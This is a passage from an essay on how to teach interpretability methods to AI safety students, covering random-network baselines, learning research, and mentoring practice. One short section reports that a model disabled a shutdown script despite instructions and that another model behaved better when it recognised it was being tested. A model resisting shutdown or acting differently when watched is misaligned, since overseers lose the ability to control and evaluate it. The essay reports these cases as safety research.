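Scale probably mattered too. Bricken and colleagues needed one shuffled copy of a tiny model, while Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of each model. But the check doesn't always take much compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single high-end GPU for each SAE, so adding their three restricted versions to an experiment of that size would take another 36 hours. For a well-funded team, compute is a weak excuse for skipping the check at that size, though a better one for SAEs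 on the largest models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests another reason the same failures recur: several incompatible explanations often fit the available evidence equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny XOR networks. If so, new methods will keep producing convincing but wrong explanations even when their inventors know the history. The paper recommends testing every finding against a suitable null model, such as the same network with all its weights randomised, with one block randomised, or only partly trained.

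The record provides little evidence about teaching, because these papers don't report which courses the researchers had taken. A more direct study would ask many researchers who have published SAE papers whether they had studied attribution, then compare how often those who had and those who hadn't included a random baseline. Even a clear difference could have another cause, since people who choose an explainability course may already be more interested in evaluation. Knowing the history also doesn't guarantee using it well. The 2025 paper on vision transformers described earlier used the randomisation test but still read too much into a pass.

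A course could teach this check with SAEs alone. Students would shuffle the weights of a one-layer transformer, train one SAE on the original model and another on the shuffled one, and label a mixed sample of features without knowing which model each came from. They would then compare their ratings with the automated scores. If they reproduced the 2023 result, the automated scores would be higher for the shuffled model, and the students would have to find the single-token features to explain why.

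## What learning research says about order and about teaching errors

In an exercise like the one with the shuffled transformer, students run into a failure before anyone explains it. Research on learning can help evaluate both this kind of teaching and the worry that early practice with LIME and SHAP leaves students attached to the wrong tools.

Two lesson plans illustrate the choice. In the first, students do LIME and SHAP exercises for three weeks before they start on mechanistic methods. In the second, they spend a single class running a saliency method on a trained network and on one with random weights, and the teacher explains the result only afterwards.

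No experiment seems to compare such plans. Bueff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work on how to teach explainability, so they had nothing to compare their own course with. The evidence has to come from studies of school mathematics, science reading, chess and programming, none of which closely resembles a graduate course on interpretability.

### Attempting a problem before the lesson

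In a method called productive failure, students attempt a problem they haven't learned to solve, usually fail, and then get a lesson that builds on their attempts. For example, they might invent ways to measure how consistent an athlete is before the teacher introduces variance. A comparison group gets the lesson before the problem.

Across 53 studies with 166 comparisons, students who started with a problem scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual understanding and transfer than students who had the lesson first (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). This average includes lessons with and without the full productive failure design. If scores follow a bell curve, the average problem-first student would outscore about 64% of lesson-first students. On procedural knowledge, such as carrying out a calculation, the difference was −0.03, which is effectively zero.

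These figures warrant some caution because all the studies came from papers that cite the main articles on productive failure, and nearly three-quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics. In about half of the comparisons, whole classes rather than individual students got one order or the other, so the groups could also differ in their teachers or materials. A correction for publication bias, which normally lowers an estimate, raised this one to 0.87. The correction uses only the statistically significant results, so 0.87 probably overstates what a typical class would gain.

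The advantage of trying the problem first was larger when students worked in groups, produced several solutions, and had a teacher who built the lesson on those solutions. It also grew with students' level of education. Children in grades 2 to 5 did slightly better with the lesson first, while older students did better with the problem first, which is encouraging for a graduate course.

In one exception that matters for safety research, giving the lesson first had a small advantage for teaching general skills, such as changing one variable at a time in an experiment. Students use that skill when they randomise a network's weights while keeping the image and the saliency method fixed. So the evidence supports letting students puzzle over why two saliency maps look alike, but the teacher should tell them that every method needs a control rather than leave them to discover it.

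These studies vary whether students attempt a problem before or after the lesson on the same topic. They don't compare one topic with another, so they can't show whether SHAP should come before activation patching.

Education Today's *Have we been getting instruction backwards?*, a less formal report, seems to support the same conclusion. It describes a course in which about 60% of students did optional productive failure exercises before the lectures. On average 55% of students pass the course, and the success rate among those who did the exercises was 20% higher. This adds little evidence, because students who volunteer for extra work would probably have passed more often anyway.

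Failure is much less useful without an explanation. Metcalfe et al. (2024) point out that people who get a test answer wrong and aren't corrected rarely produce the right answer on a retest. They also cite a meta-analysis in which unassisted discovery had limited success, and another in which discovery combined with feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain did better. If the random-network session ended when the maps appeared, some students might conclude that their code was broken.

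### Studying mistakes and misconceptions

Teachers can also show students a mistake someone else made. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 effects from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or ordinary problem solving. The erroneous examples helped by only 0.136 standard deviations, or about two points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. They helped more when students had to explain the error or read an explanation of it.

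Some results are less favourable. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues added erroneous examples to an online fraction tutor for undergraduates and found no benefit (*Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*). Across 55 studies of mathematics, worked examples of all kinds improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations, but students gained more from correct examples than from incorrect ones, according to *Worked Examples*, an article for teachers by The Learning Scientists.

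The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning* summarises Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer's review of 40 studies. How much students benefited from studying errors depended on the prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task, and how much they already knew. The university advises teachers to ask students why a step is wrong and to avoid overwhelming novices. A student who has never computed a gradient would have little chance of explaining why a network with random weights still produces an outline of a bird.

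An erroneous fraction example contains a wrong step that the student can find, but an interpretability error may not. When someone runs Guided Backprop on a random network, every step of the calculation may be correct, and the mistake is in what the reader concludes from the picture.

Refutation texts deal with mistakes of that kind. They state a common misconception, say that it is wrong, and give the correct account. A refutation text for saliency maps might read:

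> Many people think that a map outlining the bird shows what the network has learned about birds. This is wrong. Guided Backprop draws almost the same outline when the network's weights are random, because the outline comes mostly from edges in the photograph.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 294 effects from 71 articles with 10,265 participants. Compared with other texts, refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. The topics included climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food.

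Results varied widely between studies. The 95% prediction interval for accurate beliefs ran from −0.53 to 1.26, so a new study could plausibly find anything from moderate harm to a very large benefit. Danielson and colleagues tested 26 possible reasons for the variation, including the topic, the length of the text and the readers' education, and none explained it. They also found no clear effect on attitudes, so a student might accept that one map was misleading and still be just as inclined to trust the next one.

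Critics have worried that a refutation could plant a misconception in people who didn't hold it, which could include alignment students who have never seen a saliency map. Danielson and colleagues say such backfire effects appear to be rare and small. The more serious limitation is that a short text can correct a single claim, but deeper ideas, such as the nature of scientific evidence, probably need longer and more interactive teaching. A short text may therefore be enough to teach that Guided Backprop can ignore the weights, but probably not that a convincing explanation needs a null model.

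Surprise may help students correct mistaken beliefs. In an experiment on several science topics, refutation texts still had an advantage two weeks later, and readers who reported more surprise were more likely to revise their beliefs. That is a reason to have students write down their predictions before they see the random network's map. But none of this research compares reading a refutation with running an experiment oneself, so a good written refutation might achieve much of what the session does.

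### Fixation on a familiar method

The case against early practice with LIME and SHAP draws on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from noticing a better one. In the classic experiment, participants work out how to measure an amount of water using three jugs. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 litres, they can measure 100 litres by filling the largest and pouring off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice. After five problems with this solution, participants got problems that also had a shorter one. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 litres and a target of 20 litres, the old method works, but so does 23 − 3.

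Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80% of participants missed the shorter method after working through five introductory problems. On the next problem, which could be solved only by the shorter method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the introductory problems. So fixation doesn't require three weeks of practice. But participants were tested straight after the practice, and the result can't show whether the effect would last until a student's first research project.

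Bilalić and colleagues then asked strong chess players with years of practice to find the quickest win in a position that contained a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves. The Grand Masters all found the shorter win, as did 50% of International Masters, 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters. When the researchers moved one piece so that the famous checkmate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the shorter win found it. The familiar solution had lowered these players' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

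Fluency clearly hindered many experts, but it hindered the strongest players least. They also knew both solutions well, whereas a student with three weeks of SHAP and no experience of patching does not know both methods well.

The effect is also easy to underestimate. Twelve other experts, who saw both solutions, predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. A teacher fluent in both SHAP and patching might similarly overestimate how often students will switch methods when they need to.

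Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that the effect weakens when the familiar move is a blunder. They tracked the eye movements of 17 expert and 17 novice players. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it and kept looking at that part of the board throughout. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

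The comparison is imperfect because Sheridan and Reingold used only one "good but not best" problem and always presented it before the three with blunders, so players may have become more suspicious as they went along. Still, the result suggests that practising a method until it is fluent and studying why it failed carry different risks.

A SHAP chart often resembles the good but inferior move. It gives a usable answer about which inputs mattered, but the student can't tell from it that patching would answer the research question better. A student who has watched a method fail is more like the player who sees the blunder. The chess players worked out the danger for themselves, which may be a reason to have students run the random network rather than hear about it.

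Research is also slower and more social than chess. Players in the first experiment typically spent under ten seconds looking for an alternative to the famous checkmate, while a researcher has weeks to reconsider and has colleagues or reviewers who may suggest another method.

### Interference between similar tools

Programming comes closer to interpretability, because experienced people have to learn a new technical tool that resembles an old one. *Here We Go Again* (Shrestha, Botta and colleagues, 2020) examined 450 questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow in which the writer related one language to another. In 276, the writer had carried over a wrong assumption from the other language, and in the remaining 174 the assumption was right.

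One R programmer, for instance, wanted to change selected values in a table using Python. The most direct translation from R acted on a copy of the data, so it didn't do what the programmer expected. By contrast, a Java programmer correctly guessed that Kotlin could work out a variable's type without an explicit declaration.

The share of correct assumptions ranged from 20% for Kotlin and Java to 53% for two other pairs. Shrestha and colleagues warn that the overall figure of 61% wrong is not an error rate. People post questions on Stack Overflow when they are confused, not when their assumptions turn out to be correct. The study also had no comparison group of newcomers who had never learned another language. Most of the 16 professional programmers interviewed had taught themselves the new language, often by relating it to one they knew. The study shows that old knowledge can interfere,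 but not that these programmers would have learned faster without it.

SHAP could help and interfere in the same ways. Experience with baselines should carry over to patching, as in Cambridge's order. But because SHAP scores satisfy completeness, a student may expect the effects of patching single components to add up. Those effects need not add up, as the earlier example of two sufficient clues showed for input features.

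The closest tests of topic order are experiments that vary which programming tool students learn first. In one 15-week study, some students spent the first five weeks on block-based programming, assembling programs from visual pieces, while others programmed in text. All of them then spent ten weeks on Java. The groups differed in conceptual learning after the first five weeks, but that difference and the differences in attitude had disappeared by the end of the study. Their programming practices in Java were the same.

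If interpretability works similarly, both the benefit and the harm of a SHAP unit could fade during a long course on mechanistic methods. A few days of mechanistic training may be too short for either to fade.

### What the research predicts for the two plans

| Line of research | Three weeks of LIME and SHAP | One session with a random network |
|---|---|---|
| Productive failure | Exercises before lectures should deepen understanding of Shapley values; no prediction for patching | Better understanding of why the maps look alike, if the lesson builds on students' own ideas |
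| Worked errors | Correct examples are the better way to learn the tools | A small gain, if students explain what went wrong |
| Refutation texts | Students keep their misreadings unless the teacher names and corrects them | Fewer students treat a plausible map as proof of learning |
| Fixation | Some students settle for a SHAP chart when another method would be better | Low risk, because students meet the method through its failure |
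| Programming languages | Some useful analogies and some false assumptions | Little of either |
| Blocks before text | Early differences fade with enough later practice | The same |

The predictions for the three-week plan depend on what students do in that time. If they run SHAP on one clean dataset after another and each chart looks sensible, they are learning under the conditions that produce fixation. If they spend the last week building the deceptive classifier that fools LIME and SHAP, they practise the methods and also study a failure. None of the research, including the studies of people who use explanations, shows which of these effects would be stronger.

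The random-network session has a different weakness. If students only run code that the teacher has written and look at the output, they are watching a demonstration, and the research on productive failure hardly applies. They need a problem to attempt. A version that meets more of the conditions would go as follows:

1. In small groups, students propose ways to check whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned.
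2. They predict what will happen to the map when the weights are random, and write the prediction down.
3. They run Guided Backprop and plain gradients on the same photograph, using a trained network and a random one.
4. Each group tries to explain why one method's maps changed and the other's hardly did.
5. The teacher takes up their explanations, states the misconception and corrects it, and then gives the general rule about controls.
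6. Students design an equivalent check for a probe.

Plain gradients belong in the session because they passed the test. Without them, students could easily replace one misconception with another, that every saliency map is worthless. The teacher can use the last step to check whether students have learned how to test methods or only a fact about Guided Backprop. A group that suggests training the same probe on a randomised model has probably understood the rule.

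## What researchers advise beginners, and what the time costs

A class on saliency maps and random weights might take two hours, which a beginner could spend on activation patching instead. Researchers who train newcomers disagree about how much of the older work is worth that time. Their advice is based on long experience with students, but not on studies with comparison groups.

### A month of basics, then research

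In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tells beginners to learn the bare minimum in at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, and then to learn by doing research. Nanda recommends spending the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then moving on to longer projects in sprints of a week or two.

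In the first month, students build a small transformer and learn four techniques that Nanda considers essential:

- activation patching
- linear probes
- using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though not training them
- maximally activating examples, the texts to which a neuron or SAE feature responds most strongly

Students should understand each one well enough to code it for GPT-2 small, using documentation and language models as much as they like. Steering vectors and direct logit attribution are optional. LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and integrated gradients are on neither list.

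Direct logit attribution scores parts of the network rather than words in the prompt, so it is not an exception, though it sounds like one. The residual stream is a sum, so if the researcher holds a normalisation step fixed, the raw score of a possible next word splits into one share per component.

Nanda keeps the list short because students find out which gaps in their knowledge matter by working on a project, and can't tell from months of reading. Nanda often sees academics spend months reading first. Nanda doesn't argue against the classical methods. LIME and SHAP are presumably absent because a first project on a language model seldom needs them, and a student whose project did need SHAP could learn it then.

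The guide also leaves room for older work later. For longer projects, Nanda warns that people often repeat existing research by accident, and that nobody will believe a paper whose author doesn't know the standard baselines and pitfalls. Nanda doesn't know how to teach experimental design except through experience, and suggests that students take apart the experiments in papers they admire. The 2018 paper on randomisation tests would suit that exercise well, because its main experiment is simple to describe but people can easily overinterpret the results.

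### The turn to simpler methods

Three months after the guide's last update, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the easiest methods first: prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's chain of thought.

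In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they never had to look at its activations.

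The other example did require access to the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Attribution might have shown which words led the model to recognise a test, but it could not have changed how the model responded to them.

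The Gemini investigation has more in common with attribution than with activation patching. The researchers changed one part of the input and watched the model's behaviour, as students do with Huang's minimal pairs at Stanford. The turn to simpler methods therefore makes reasoning about inputs more useful for safety students. It is a weaker reason to teach LIME and SHAP, because a researcher who can rewrite one suspicious sentence and rerun the model doesn't need a score for every word.

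Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of misbehaving models often depend on what a model was "thinking" or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". The second is close to the question attribution methods try to answer, but applied to an AI agent's long working record instead of a loan application. This is a good practical reason to teach safety students some attribution, especially removal and resampling, which work on long texts without access to gradients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, likewise places input attribution outside mechanistic interpretability but notes that non-mechanistic methods can help with mechanistic analysis.

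Nanda's view of SAEs has also changed. Nanda and colleagues think they made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations instead of whether they helped with a task. The 2025 guide still lists using SAEs as essential, but describes small improvements to them as a fad that is nearly over. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as a simple, "really boring" technique that works.

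A course designed in early 2024 might reasonably have spent weeks on training SAEs, and much of that material would have lost its value within two years. Any long unit on a particular tool, including SHAP, carries the same risk. Knowing how to choose a baseline or a control should stay useful for longer.

Some researchers object to the new approach. One commenter on the post argued that asking how each project will be useful discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and that their own team disagrees about how much open-ended work to do. The dispute matters little for a beginner's syllabus because both sides want students to start experimenting early.

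### What the results of mentoring can show

Nanda also trains researchers through MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the autumn programme ran for ten weeks, and fellows normally spend 40 hours a week on research. They have no common syllabus and learn from their mentors, workshops on the research process and seminars. MATS tests applicants to its empirical track on research taste and technical skills.

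Nanda's stream adds a stage before the fellowship. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, some of whom would continue to the full programme. In the previous round, participants planned their own part-time preparation for three weeks, then spent two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs, and about eight people went on to the full programme. The sprint also helps people find other mentors. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, a page for the winter 2027 round, says Conmy will interview sprint participants whom Nanda can't take.

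Five of the eight scholars in one cohort had little experience in mechanistic interpretability at the start, and Nanda says that the typical scholar is joint first author of at least one paper at a leading conference. The median participant in the exploration phase rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as how they would otherwise have spent the time.

These figures show that some beginners can do publishable research without months of reading. They don't show that a week on attribution would have held them back, because every scholar followed much the same path. Nanda had also selected the scholars through a research task of about 12 hours and then the sprint, and he met each pair for 90 minutes a week. People chosen and supported this carefully might do well after almost any introduction.

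Some participants may already have known the classical methods. Of the 33 people whose backgrounds Nanda lists for four recent cohorts, 13 were graduate students, recent doctoral graduates or postdocs in machine learning. If they had learned LIME and SHAP at university, their success isn't evidence for or against skipping those methods.

Nanda acknowledges that there is no single correct way to learn research. Madeleine L (2026) similarly tells readers of *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* to treat its advice as possibilities to test. The post collects advice mostly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford, and its main suggestion is "Do things. Ideally with other people." The caution is sensible, since people who tried the same approach and left the field are unlikely to be at the conference.

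### Casper's case for reading more widely

In 2023, Stephen Casper, whose planted-trigger benchmark tested LIME and SHAP, reported often hearing people in AI safety advise junior researchers not to spend much time on the literature. Casper warned that neglecting the wider field was "a recipe for developing insularity and blind spots". Casper had co-written a 2022 survey of over 300 works, in which only 4 of the 21 subsections relied substantially on research from the safety community, and only one was about circuits.

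But Casper is also a severe critic of attribution methods, and considers them poorly evaluated and unlikely to matter much to engineers, who could learn the same things by checking how the model handles the inputs. It is therefore consistent to want safety students to read about saliency maps while hoping they never rely on them.

Casper's main example of reinvention is research on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on separating them followed. Olah and colleagues described the same kind of neuron in image models in 2017 and 2020, later calling it "polysemantic" and using the word "superposition". Casper says Olah and colleagues engaged too little with the earlier work, and that two groups have since studied the same problem under different names.

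Safety researchers have also duplicated older techniques. In 2022, safety researchers introduced an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, so that each would have a clearer meaning. Casper points out that AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, already used a form of competition between neurons.

Casper drew several other parallels, and readers disputed some of them:

| Work in the safety community | Earlier work that Casper compares it to | Reply |
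|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons and superposition | Entangled representations | Two groups can usefully approach one idea from different angles |
| Reverse-engineering circuits by hand | Program synthesis, which generates code from examples or specifications | "Reinventing" is far too strong a word |
| Detecting deceptive models | Detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off | Deception is a vaguer category and may not change behaviour so sharply |

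The replies also show that it is hard to tell from a missing citation whether researchers knew about earlier work. One commenter suggested that causal scrubbing, which Berkeley's course teaches, overlapped with earlier research on causal abstraction. One of the developers of causal scrubbing answered that they had known that research well, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

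Another commenter argued that rediscovery can be productive, because people don't absorb everything they read and can learn general skills by working something out themselves. Casper accepted that this can happen but saw no sign of it in these cases, and described being confused and held back by the differences in terminology. Neither gave an example that would let readers compare how long rediscovery took with how long reading would have taken.

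"Entanglement" describes a mixture, while "superposition" is one explanation for it, that there are too few neurons for the concepts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image model behind some of the best-known examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data.

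Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, Casper equated the two terms too quickly, since someone could be right about the mixture but wrong about its cause. It would also support Casper's broader worry, because much of a close-knit field would have accepted an explanation on the evidence of a few famous examples.

A better teaching example comes from research on compressing networks. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues showed that just deleting some of the weights in a random network can make it perform a task. A circuit might therefore work in isolation because of the search that selected it, and reveal little about what the full network does. A student who knew that result would have a good reason to run the same circuit search on a random network.

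Casper's examples come from research on representations, program synthesis, trojans, compression and probes, and three weeks of LIME and SHAP would not have introduced students to any of that research.

### Two communities with different reading lists

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) helps explain why safety researchers passed over attribution. When Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, and doubts about them were growing. Olah chose the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. People who entered the field through circuits research therefore learned early on to see attribution as separate from their own work.

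When the same researchers turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had already spent about five years studying how neural networks represent language. The NLP researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods, but relied mainly on probes, attention maps, the geometry of representations and experiments on individual neurons. They had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at a leading conference from 2020. Research on circuits continued this existing NLP work, although it was a new direction for people who worked on images.

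Safety researchers and NLP researchers each missed much of the other group's work. Until mid-2023, safety researchers mostly shared their findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know about this work. Safety researchers overlooked years of papers on probing. Nanda's 2022 guide, for example, credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular introductions often started their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

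Academic databases would not have helped much. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science and found 960 publications from 2024 for "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They note that the databases omit blogs and forums, and that many relevant papers don't use the term.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka believe the clash between the two groups eventually led to a productive exchange. A year earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe were more guarded. They saw more shared speakers and conferences, but noted that safety researchers still tended to avoid specialist NLP venues. Their evidence includes social media complaints, which show that NLP researchers were frustrated but not how much work was duplicated. Wiegreffe also belongs to the older community and replied to Jain and Wallace in the debate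 about attention.

None of these researchers says whether safety students should take a unit on LIME and SHAP. But the history weakens the argument that such a unit would stop newcomers from repeating old mistakes, because for that purpose they most need the literature on probes, including the early tests on random embeddings. The saliency literature comes second, although it has become more relevant since researchers returned to gradient-based attribution to find circuits.

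### What the hours would displace

The share of course time that attribution takes up depends on how long the course is. The table compares Nanda's month of about 200 hours with BlueDot Impact's 30-hour course, using 50 hours for a full-time week to match Nanda's estimate.

| Time on attribution | Share of Nanda's month | Share of BlueDot's course |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour session | 1% | 7% |
| Five-hour unit | 2.5% | 17% |
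| One full-time week | 25% | More than the whole course |
| Three full-time weeks | 75% | Five times the whole course |

At BlueDot, a five-hour unit on attribution would have to replace another unit, such as the one on AI control or scalable oversight. Attribution would then get as much time as mechanistic interpretability. That seems a poor choice for students who want an overview of safety research and may never work on interpretability.

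Even a two-hour session would take up a whole discussion or most of the reading in a unit of BlueDot's course. Each unit consists of two or three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour discussion with about eight other students and an expert. The students also don't need to know how to compute a gradient, because a two-hour introductory course covers the background they need. They could instead compare prepared saliency maps from a trained network and a random one, which might take 20 minutes of an existing discussion.

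A week on LIME and SHAP would leave three weeks of Nanda's month for building a transformer and learning the four essential techniques. It would also take the time students could spend on one five-day project or several one-day projects, and Nanda expects them to learn the most from projects. A two-hour session would take 1% of the month. Students could easily lose that much time to a bug in their code, so lack of time is a weak reason to leave the session out.

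The unit takes even less extra time if it covers something the course would teach anyway. Students need to learn about controls before they can trust a probe, and about baselines before they can choose what to patch in. If half of a five-hour unit covered those two topics, it would add two and a half hours to the course. A week spent learning to run the LIME and SHAP software would save much less time, because students would still have to learn how to access a model's activations.
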